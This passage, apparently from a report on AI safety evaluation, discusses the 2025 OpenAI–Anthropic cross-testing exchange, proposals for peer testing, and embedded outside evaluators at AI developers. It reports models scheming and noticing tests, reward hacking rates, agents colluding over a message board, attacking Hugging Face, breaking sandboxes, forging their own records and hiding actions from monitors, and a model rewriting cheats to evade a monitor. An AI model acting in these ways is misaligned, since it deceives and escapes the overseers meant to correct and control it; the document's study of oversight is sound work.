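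o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, and o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning had higher ones, but there was almost no difference between the two companies. OpenAI's staff learned more from reading the models' reasoning than from the rates. o3's reasoning was usually explicit about plans to lie, whereas Opus 4's often avoided words related to deception even when the model was deceiving, which would make it harder to monitor. Some models also recognised that they were being tested, so their good behaviour in the tests may not carry over to real work.

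### Why the scores don't give a ranking

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, but readers made them anyway. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be aligned "as well or better" than its own models overall. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, a careful summary that mentions the tests' limits, reported that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's models.

Companies build tests around the failures of their own models, which can make those models look worse than others. Suppose a tester collects 100 prompts that all fooled model A. Model B might fail only 40 of them, but if the tester had collected prompts that fooled B, the result could have been reversed. OpenAI's testers had found many of their multi-turn arguments by trying them on particular OpenAI models, and then replayed them to Claude. As OpenAI acknowledged, Claude's lead over o3 on this test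 was therefore to be expected.

Tests that a company designs around its own models' faults can be unfair to those models, and can miss faults that only another company's models have. Almost all of OpenAI's scheming scenarios came from attempts to catch its smaller reasoning models scheming, and Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude.

The testing software, by contrast, put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a simple text-based system it had built for Claude, instead of OpenAI's own tool-calling method. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Typically, the model wrote that it was using a tool and then ended its turn without calling it. Bowman and colleagues doubt that this changed their results on misuse or sycophancy much, but it made the tests of deception and self-preservation harder to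 interpret. They gave no scores for those tests.

An unfair handicap can even make a model look safer, because a model that can't finish the ordinary task will also tend to fail at sabotage. In SHADE-Arena, the Claude models were much better at hidden sabotage than OpenAI's. But Anthropic's software didn't carry a model's hidden reasoning over from one turn to the next, so o3 and o4-mini kept losing theirs. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how well the models could work with this software.

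Results also depend on settings, and there isn't always a neutral choice. OpenAI asked models to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, and had users try to extract it. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. OpenAI's models also accept a layer of developer instructions that Claude doesn't have, so OpenAI left it out of its main comparison to be fair. With that layer included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so the main comparison understated how well OpenAI's models could do in practice.

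The 70% figure also depends on web search being off, a setting OpenAI chose to see what models do when they don't know something. With search on, current models did so well on the short factual questions that the test became almost trivial.

Some findings hold up despite all this. The most convincing is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are weak against misuse, because this appeared both in Anthropic's simulated conversations and in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which used different prompts and a different scoring system. The evidence for o3's superiority is weaker, because o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models in tests by Anthropic's second agent, which chose its own lines of attack.

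### A fairer exchange

Two companies that wanted to do this again could avoid most of these problems with a procedure like the following.

1. They agree on a few narrow questions and write down what would count as a failure. "Will the model help to plan an attack if the system prompt encourages it?" is a question that tests can answer. "Which company's models are safer?" is not.

2. They fix the exact version of each model and the settings, including reasoning, tools, web search, filters and the number of attempts. Each test runs once under settings common to all the models and once under those the model's own developer recommends. The developer also tries out the tester's software beforehand, which would probably have exposed the tool errors of 2025 before they affected any results.

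3. They swap tests, so that each company runs both sets on both companies' models. They also spend equal time looking for new attacks on each model, so that no model benefits from being unfamiliar. Some tests stay secret until the end so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

4. The tested company gets every transcript and a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to check them. It can point out broken tool calls and scoring errors, and it can look up the hidden reasoning behind a disputed answer. It can't remove a result. This step matters because automatic scoring is unreliable: OpenAI's staff concluded from reading transcripts that errors by its grader model explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on the main jailbreak test.

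5. On a date set in advance, both companies publish the original scores, the corrected scores and whatever they still disagree about. An outside body holds a copy of the plan and the results, so that neither company can quietly drop an embarrassing test. Urgent dangers go to the developer immediately. Lawyers will need to settle beforehand what competition law allows the companies to share.

6. After the developer has made changes, the rival repeats the tests that the model failed.

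Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. The 2025 exchange did not include the second test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was much better on misuse and sycophancy, and Anthropic reported progress on both with Claude Opus 4.1, but each company had tested its own new model. If the company that ran the first test also runs the second, it can check whether a fix works beyond the examples in its first report.

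The procedure would take more work than the original exchange, and the two companies disagreed about how much work that exchange took. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard software and thought the American and British government institutes could help with that. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic complained of substantial logistics. Swapping tests should be easier now because Anthropic has been releasing its test materials, including SHADE-Arena and the blackmail scenarios, for other developers and evaluators to use.

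### Whether rivals make good testers

The 2025 reports support the claim that rivals are skilled testers. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed that Claude sometimes resisted harmful requests in languages such as Guarani only because it didn't understand them. A less experienced tester might have recorded that as a successful safeguard. But experience building models doesn't guarantee that a company can run a rival's model properly, as Anthropic's trouble with tool calls shows.

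It's less clear that rivals find problems that developers miss. Anthropic reported strengths in OpenAI's reasoning models similar to those OpenAI had already seen, and the weaknesses it reported mostly matched problems OpenAI was working on. Its tests in areas that OpenAI had given less attention, such as whistleblowing, were more novel. Anthropic also learned about limitations in its own models and improved its tests. These benefits are real, but limited for a company looking for unknown dangers.

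In the exchange, Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI praised Claude's handling of instructions and publicly corrected a scoring error that had favoured its own models. Neither company tried to discredit the other. This looks like honest work, but two companies might also behave this way if each knew the other was about to publish a report on its products. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

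Anthropic and OpenAI are probably more tempted to exaggerate each other's faults now. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, that OpenAI is seeking a valuation of around $1 trillion, and that executives at each have pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans. A damaging safety report in the weeks before a share sale could cost the tested company a great deal of money.

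OpenAI and Anthropic also have interests in common. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that, in the summer of 2026, the two companies were lobbying to make sure that competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, would have to follow the same government rules. Ehsan (2026) warns in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two market leaders could end up certifying each other in a way that keeps smaller companies out without making anyone safer.

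Ehsan, who writes for investors, also explains why a company's lawyers might object. If a rival warns a developer in writing that a model is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Musk has used the same point to argue for peer testing, saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous". The risk of a lawsuit would give developers a reason to heed warnings, but a company can avoid that risk by refusing to take part. Ehsan concludes that a voluntary scheme is unstable and that a rule for every company would work better.

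Developers also worry that competitors will copy their models. Anyone with access to a model can collect its answers and use them to train a cheaper one, a practice called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about Chinese companies' attempts to do this, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Limiting the number and type of queries would reduce the risk, since a safety test needs far fewer answers than training a model does.

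Goodwill between competitors can also disappear quickly. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025, after the tests but before the reports came out. It accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service by letting programmers use Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The dispute would have made retesting difficult.

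A similar dispute arose in 2026, when OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to Grok Build, a coding tool owned by Musk's SpaceX, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI reversed the decision in December after the companies agreed on stronger protections for the models and their outputs, Reuters reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. A contract can evidently keep access open even between companies whose leaders are suing or insulting each other. A peer-testing contract should guarantee access until the retest is over, even if the companies are in a dispute about something else.

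On balance, rivals are useful for finding faults in a model but much less useful for showing that it is safe. If a rival finds a way to make a model help with a bomb, the developer or a neutral evaluator can repeat the attack, so the rival's motives don't matter. Nobody can check in the same way a test that found no faults, so a developer that cites such a test as proof of safety should have to show how hard the rival tried.

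### Attempts to repeat and widen it

After the 2025 exchange, Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped that peer testing would become a "regular practice". The companies planned more joint tests and wanted Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to adopt the idea, according to iAfrica. But in their report, Bowman and colleagues, including Carlini, expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers with less effort.

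OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second exchange in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarised the terms. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement that would have given each company API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones. Each would have promised not to keep the other's data.

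Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* both described the negotiations as ongoing in late September. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary, but The Information's word "neared" fits Ehsan's account better. No second exchange between the two companies had appeared by early December.

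The draft terms would have been an improvement in one way, because a binding contract is harder to abandon than an informal arrangement. But they would have excluded the kind of unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A promise not to keep data could also make the results harder to check, unless the contract exempted transcripts.

At a conference in September 2026, Musk proposed a much bigger effort, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, his own company and three or four leading Chinese developers would each run their safety tests on all the others' models as soon as possible. EFE's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* quotes his argument that companies would no longer be marking their own homework. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called the proposal the smartest safety idea in months, according to Ehsan.

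Musk's plan would require 56 sets of tests with eight companies, or 72 with nine. It would also give Chinese developers access to American models, when American companies are trying to restrict that access for fear of copying. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts thought Trump and Xi Jinping were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI deal when they met the following week. An exchange among a few American companies would be a more realistic start.

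For models already on sale, an outside tester can now make much of the comparison that Musk wants. Gray Swan, a startup, runs the same tests on models from many companies. One test measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from December 2026 in which GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, did it about half the time (50.9%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, did it even more often (62.8%). Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, though it has developed other tests with Nvidia, which makes its own models.

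In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the independent groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for work inside the company (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the evaluation, the groups can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. OpenAI and Anthropic offered each other none of these in 2025.

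## Deciding what embedded evaluators can examine

Outside evaluators who are given a desk and a company laptop still have to agree with the developer on which systems they may open, whom they may question and how long they may stay. These terms affect what they can find out. Charnock and colleagues, writing in September 2026, go through these choices and recommend an answer to each. Their basic standard is that an embedded evaluator should see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators could have that access from home, as remote employees do, but expect more from work on site.

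### What evaluators gain by working inside

The main advantage of embedding evaluators is that they can study the real systems. If a developer instead built a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders to test remotely, they would struggle to check that the copy was accurate, and it would quickly go out of date because developers keep changing their models, tools and permissions. Some faults also lie in the connection between two systems that each work as designed. For example, a monitor that is good at spotting bad behaviour can still miss an agent whose activity never reaches it. To find such a fault, an evaluator has to trace an action from the agent to the person who reads the alarm.

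Embedded evaluators can also ask follow-up questions more easily because they are there in person. Requests from remote evaluators take longer, especially if the material is sensitive. Someone in the building can compare what the company wrote down with what its staff do.

Embedding can also protect the developer's secrets, because evaluators who work on site can use the company's machines and leave everything on them. Deep remote access means sending credentials over the internet to an organisation whose defences may be weaker than the developer's own. In its *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

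A standing arrangement also saves time after an accident. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. A team that already had accounts and a contract could have started at once.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the July incident at all. Apollo is an evaluator that has been preparing to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the claim is hard to dispute, since most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. It does not show that embedded evaluators would have caught the incident.

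Apollo Research (2026) also worries about models that notice when they are being tested. It reports that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and says more capable models will probably be better at hiding such suspicions. An evaluator inside the company can compare a model's test results with logs of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

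Some useful work doesn't require any of this. Evaluators can test a model through an API shortly before release, and a developer can offer mid-training checkpoints the same way. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators could begin by writing tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints. A company that isn't ready to host evaluators could therefore still allow much more outside evaluation than most have.

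### The first two engagements

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring and found previously unknown weaknesses. The design was narrow, with one person examining one subject for a fixed period and only a tentative plan for a follow-up.

The second engagement was an investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to work out how its agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

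- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour (a question OpenAI asked for)

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the later compromise of its own network. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were also out of scope.

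The investigators' visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI's staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. If the work had ended on schedule, the report would have relied on a much smaller set, selected by the company under investigation. The investigators revised the report substantially after each return visit.

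METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of the unreleased research model, and the other 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn more about the scoring, which they had misunderstood.

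The agents also worked on falsifying their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show something other than the command it ran. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot, but they could have missed better forgeries.

The investigators didn't have full access. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

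The investigation's biggest weakness was its reading of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days. So the investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the agent analysing it did not make clear that this was deceptive.

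GPT-5.6 Sol was an uncomfortable choice of assistant because it had taken part in the attack. METR caught no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. METR also says the job would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, which is surely right. The report's counts are probably more reliable than its accounts of particular agents, because the investigators could check a count against a sample, while many of the accounts came from summaries they had no time to verify.

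In a third engagement that autumn, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and again found new vulnerabilities, METR reported on 22 October.

### Access, information and time

When a company promises "access", it may mean any of three things. The first is the ability to run and probe the model, through anything from an API to the weights themselves. The second is information about how the company trained the model, what the model has done and how it is monitored. The third is the time, people and computing power that evaluators need.

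Evaluators need information, access to the model, time and computing, and a lot of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. At OpenAI, the investigators had a lot of information about the research model but no access to it, so they could study what it had done but couldn't try it in a new situation. They were also short of time and computing at first. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, and had raised the limit tenfold by the last visit. METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. Without those credits and the higher limit, the investigators would have learned much less from the same transcripts.

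According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies it assessed earlier in the year shared models and answered questions, but the only embedded work METR could draw on was the exercise at Anthropic.

A developer that announces an embedded assessment should therefore give details of all three. Two people with "full access" for a week could easily learn less than they would from three months with an API and a stack of documents.

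### What to look at

Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks from internal use. They recommend that every embedded assessment cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment.

Monitoring comes first because evaluators have already shown that they can test it. They would check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how well the monitors recognise harmful behaviour, and whether a warning reaches someone in time. Companies' own figures can mislead on all of these, for instance when a company measures one category of activity very well but overlooks another. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, yet the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the July break-in.

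The monitors' accuracy depends heavily on what they can see. In METR's experiments, letting them read a model's reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour they caught from 52% to 80%. Accuracy also depends on how much the model does to avoid detection. Anthropic's monitors for training runs caught about 90% of known cheating methods. But when the company let a model read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite its cheats in response, about 40% of the cheats scored below the threshold for a serious warning. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically harsh, and it may be, but an outside evaluator should decide how harsh the test is. Anthropic also admits that it hasn't extensively tested the later stages, in which software summarises the warnings and people review them. The drawback of examining monitoring is that the findings go out of date quickly, because a company may change its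 monitors soon after the evaluators leave.

The second area, limits on agents, matters when monitoring fails. Developers can confine an agent to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), block its access to the internet, and withhold the passwords and computing power it would need to run on its own. Evaluators would check whether these limits hold, for example by telling a capable model to try to escape. Limits failed at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and one of Meta's models broke into another company after a similar misconfiguration. Anthropic has reported that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. But details of a company's defences are among the most sensitive information it could show an outsider, and when Charnock and colleagues wrote, they knew of no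 embedded assessment that had covered this area.

Alignment is the hardest of the three to assess. Training can reward the wrong behaviour by accident, and the evidence may disappear before the model is finished. For example, halfway through training a model might write openly about deceiving its developers, then later stop writing about it but behave the same way. Someone who tests only the finished model would see nothing wrong. At the start of one stage of training, OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its reasoning about 2% of the time that it might be in a test. Later, it did so more than 20% of the time. Evaluators with checkpoints from during training can see when such a change began and look for the training data that caused it.

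Embedded evaluators could also examine whether today's alignment methods will still work on the next models. One suggestion is to ask the company's researchers whether they expect current techniques to remain reliable in three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready. These interviews require few resources, and the answers might be the most interesting part of a report. The rest of an alignment assessment requires a lot of computing power and some of the few people who are as skilled as the developer's senior researchers.

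These three areas are meant as a minimum. Evaluators could also examine how well a company protects its weights, how its leaders make decisions about safety, or whether it is keeping a promise to slow down. Internal use is a good place to start because the recent incidents happened there and outsiders have the least view of it. But a list agreed in advance will always leave something out. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to look for problems nobody has thought of yet, which requires some permission to look beyond the list.

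### How to tell whether access is sufficient

Employee-like access sounds like a clear standard, but employees at the same company see very different things. It's better to start from the questions that an assessment should answer and work back to the access it needs. METR did this for accidents in July 2026, when it published a list of questions that a thorough outside investigation should settle. Six of the seven questions at OpenAI came close to ones on that list. Three subjects on the list fell outside the agreement:

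- whether the misconduct was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it

A company deciding whether to keep training similar models would need to know all three. By METR's own measure, the access at OpenAI was enough to describe what happened but not to judge how worried anyone should be about the next model. METR, which sees its job as informing the public, has also published a proposal for keeping people better informed about the risk of losing control of frontier AI.

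A similar measure exists for models that haven't yet done any harm. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently before it continues. They concern subversion, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. The claims and the table's first column are Apollo's. The other two columns draw on Charnock and colleagues' reporting on the evidence needed and recent failures.

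| Claim | What evaluators would need to check it | Why they might doubt it now |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A random sample of training tasks, checkpoints from during training | Anthropic's screening let some problematic training tasks through |
| Strong tests find no tendency toward subversion | The model, its reasoning, and enough computing power to try hard | Anthropic's automated tests missed severe misalignment in a model that readily joined a simulated Hugging Face attack |
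| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of internal use, and evidence of what the monitors covered | OpenAI's reasoning monitors were off during the July tests |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Live monitors, the model's reasoning, the settings used in training | An error at Anthropic based rewards partly on models' private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach them to disguise it |

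If a company won't provide what a row of the table requires, its evaluators can't vouch for that claim, even if the company cooperates in other ways. API access would help with the second claim but hardly at all with the others.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't usually make risk claims precise enough to check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to seize control. A good score on an alignment test might only mean that training taught the model to pass such tests.

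Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state precisely what they believe about their models' safety, and that evaluators try to confirm or refute it. This answers the first half of Cotra's objection but not the second. One clear case of sabotage in the logs would refute Apollo's third claim, but confirming the second would take a test that everyone trusts, and none exists. For the next year or two, embedded evaluators will probably be much more convincing when they report a fault than when they report finding none.

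### Systems, people and records

Evaluators can get evidence by using the company's systems, talking to its staff or reading its documents. Charnock and colleagues think most assessments need all three, so that evaluators can check one against another.

Working with the systems directly gives the strongest evidence, because evaluators can see for themselves whether a safeguard works. It is also risky for the company, because a test on a live monitor might set off false alarms or interrupt somebody's work. The company can label the evaluators' activity so that staff recognise it.

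Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which rule everyone ignores or which alarm goes off so often that people have stopped checking it. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, who helped them understand how the datasets came about. But people may be careful in front of a visitor, or move an awkward discussion to a channel the visitor can't read.

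Documents help evaluators check a company's past claims. A report that a monitor catches 80% of attacks is less reassuring if the records show that the attacks were weak. Incident logs can also help evaluators decide where to look next. The burden is mostly legal and clerical, since someone has to check the files for personal data and unrelated secrets before handing them over.

Developers should grant evaluators' relevant requests by default and give a specific reason when they refuse one. The burden of justification should fall on the developer because evaluators can't always explain why they need a file before they have seen it.

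Anthropic has come fairly close to this. In October 2026, it announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices with roughly the same access as its internal risk teams, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with an alignment colleague. The exceptions include customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers and model architecture. The last exception could matter because a change in architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning a monitor can read. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

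OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 instead tie access to what each assessment needs. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Both companies still decide what evaluators can examine. Tom's Guide wrote in October, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

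### How long and how often

An assessment can run for a fixed period, until the evaluators have answered their questions, or indefinitely. If it ends, the two sides also have to decide when the next one takes place.

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Both sides can plan staff and costs | Time may run out just as something interesting turns up |
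| Flexible length | Evaluators can follow up what they find | Costs are hard to predict, and the sides may disagree about when to stop |
| Continuous presence | No gaps, and evaluators can check that repairs last | It ties up the most staff, and evaluators may grow close to their hosts |
| One-off visits when the developer chooses | Easy to arrange, good for trying out a method | The developer may invite people only when it expects good news |
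| Regular visits | Evaluators can compare results over time | The developer has time to tidy up beforehand |
| Visits after set events, such as an accident or a jump in ability | Attention goes where the risk has changed | Often only the developer knows that the event has happened |
| Unannounced visits | Evaluators see ordinary conditions | Vetting, escorts and interviews are hard to arrange without notice |

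Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where that isn't possible yet, they would accept regular visits of flexible length, plus extra visits after specified events, though they say this would give much weaker assurance.

Other industries provide precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps staff permanently on site at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Both regulators have a legal right of access, which embedded evaluators lack.

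The argument for a continuous presence is convincing for AI because so much changes between visits. OpenAI has described its agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. Even quarterly visits could have missed the important weeks. The investigation that grew from two days to six is also good evidence for flexible length, because nobody knew at the start which data would be incomplete.

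A team that is always on site also gets much of the benefit of an unannounced visit without having to arrange one. It can pick a day at random and ask to see that morning's alarms.

Staffing would be difficult. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need 36 qualified evaluators in total, many of whom would have to leave other safety work. Evaluators could reasonably start by working continuously at the two or three companies with the most capable models and visiting the others regularly.

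### What it costs, and how banks and nuclear plants manage

Developers worry most about trade secrets. An embedded evaluator might learn how a company trains its models or what it plans to build next, and some of that knowledge is in people's heads, which no security system can search. Banks face a milder version of this problem. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank provides a lockable room and workstations, and the inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them. A developer could do the same and stop evaluators from taking copies. Anthropic has added another barrier by keeping the embedded team's work from METR researchers who collaborate with it on other projects.

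These protections can go too far. Written by someone who had just run a long assessment of several AI companies, *total research transparency would be nice* complains that evaluators have to justify in advance all the information they want to share with the public. If evaluators also had to justify their access to each system, they would spend much of their time asking for permission.

Evaluators will also learn things by accident, since they might overhear a conversation about a product or see an unrelated project on somebody's screen. Nuclear inspection offers two remedies. American nuclear plants escort visitors through their protected areas. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, limits its inspectors to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, and the host country may send someone with them. Agreed points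 would work well for a few very sensitive places, such as the systems that store a model's weights. A permanent escort would not suit a team that stays for months, because few employees will speak frankly in front of one. Seating the evaluators away from unrelated teams would achieve most of the same protection.

Evaluators also need rules about where they can work next. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. AI developers would need a broader rule, since they worry more about an evaluator joining a competitor than about hiring one themselves. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who has to wait before joining any competitor could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move immediately. However, fewer people will want the job if it comes with a waiting period.

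Embedding evaluators also takes staff time, because someone has to vet them, set up their accounts, answer their questions and supervise sensitive tests. The European Central Bank keeps this manageable by fixing the scope, timetable and resources of an inspection beforehand. Developers could also use standard contracts and appoint one person to handle requests. Much of the work resembles what a company does for any new employee, so the burden should be small for a firm with thousands of staff. It is heavier for the evaluators because there are far fewer of them.

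Legal exposure is harder to avoid. Once an evaluator has written down that a safeguard failed, a court may demand the document. A court made the American bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer about such a demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential. It can also let the developer remove sensitive details before publication, as the rules for nuclear plants allow. But the damaging finding would still exist, and Charnock and colleagues say that developers will mostly have to accept the risk. As long as embedding is voluntary, this is unfair to the most careful developers, because the least careful can avoid the risk by never inviting evaluators in.

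The last drawback affects the public, because evaluators who share a company's offices for a year may start to see things as its staff do, or go easy on people they eat lunch with. METR faced a milder form of this pressure after six days at OpenAI. It acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage others from inviting investigators, and that these considerations had affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for an admission few organisations would make, but readers can't tell which sentences were softened as a result.

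Nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors to keep them independent. Rotating AI evaluators would be difficult because each new one would need time to learn a developer's systems, and there are hardly enough qualified people for one team, let alone a replacement. It would be easier to have colleagues who have never worked at the company regularly review the evaluators' findings. The company would have to let those colleagues see the evidence, which means showing its secrets to a few more people.

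## Agreeing terms on time, staff contact, publication and disputes

An evaluator's contract with a developer sets how long the work lasts, whom the evaluator can question and what the public can read, so it also limits what the assessment can prove. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The two researchers worked from 21 July to 11 August with deep access to OpenAI's code, documents and some of its technical staff. They found weaknesses including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

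OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary because that was all METR and Redwood had agreed to publish. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose the redactions. They also hadn't checked OpenAI's statement that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards. A reader of the summary can be fairly confident that the monitoring had flaws in July, but can't tell whether they have been fixed or how serious the report's other findings are.

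### Notice and working time

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, on the conditions evaluators need and what they should disclose about those conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its current work at OpenAI. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology and whether the models' safeguards would stop it, follows in every assessment a set of principles that expand on AEF-1. The standard can't make a developer offer better conditions, but readers can compare an evaluator's conditions with it.

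Evaluators can get much less time than a standard calls for. SecureBio apparently got four business days to test OpenAI's model Astra, after agreeing on five, while AEF-1 calls for twenty. If those figures are right, agreeing to only five days was a bigger problem than losing one of them.

A few days is enough time to run a set of prepared questions, but not much time to find out whether a model refused because its safeguards are strong or because the first attack was clumsy. Suppose each new line of attack takes a day and has a 10% chance of exposing a particular weakness. An evaluator with four days has about a 34% chance of finding the weakness, and one with twenty days has about an 88% chance. An evaluator who finds nothing in four days therefore can't conclude much about the model.

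A good contract starts the evaluation period when the evaluator's access works, and extends it if the developer changes the model partway through. If the end date is fixed instead, usually by the product launch, every delay by the developer shortens the evaluator's time. Evaluators also need notice so they can prepare tests and free up staff. Transluce announced its pilot on 13 November, about three weeks before the planned start in early December. The six-week pilot will run across the end-of-year holidays, when some of the people Transluce wants to question may be away.

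An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists the model without a formal assessment.

### Approving the evaluators' staff

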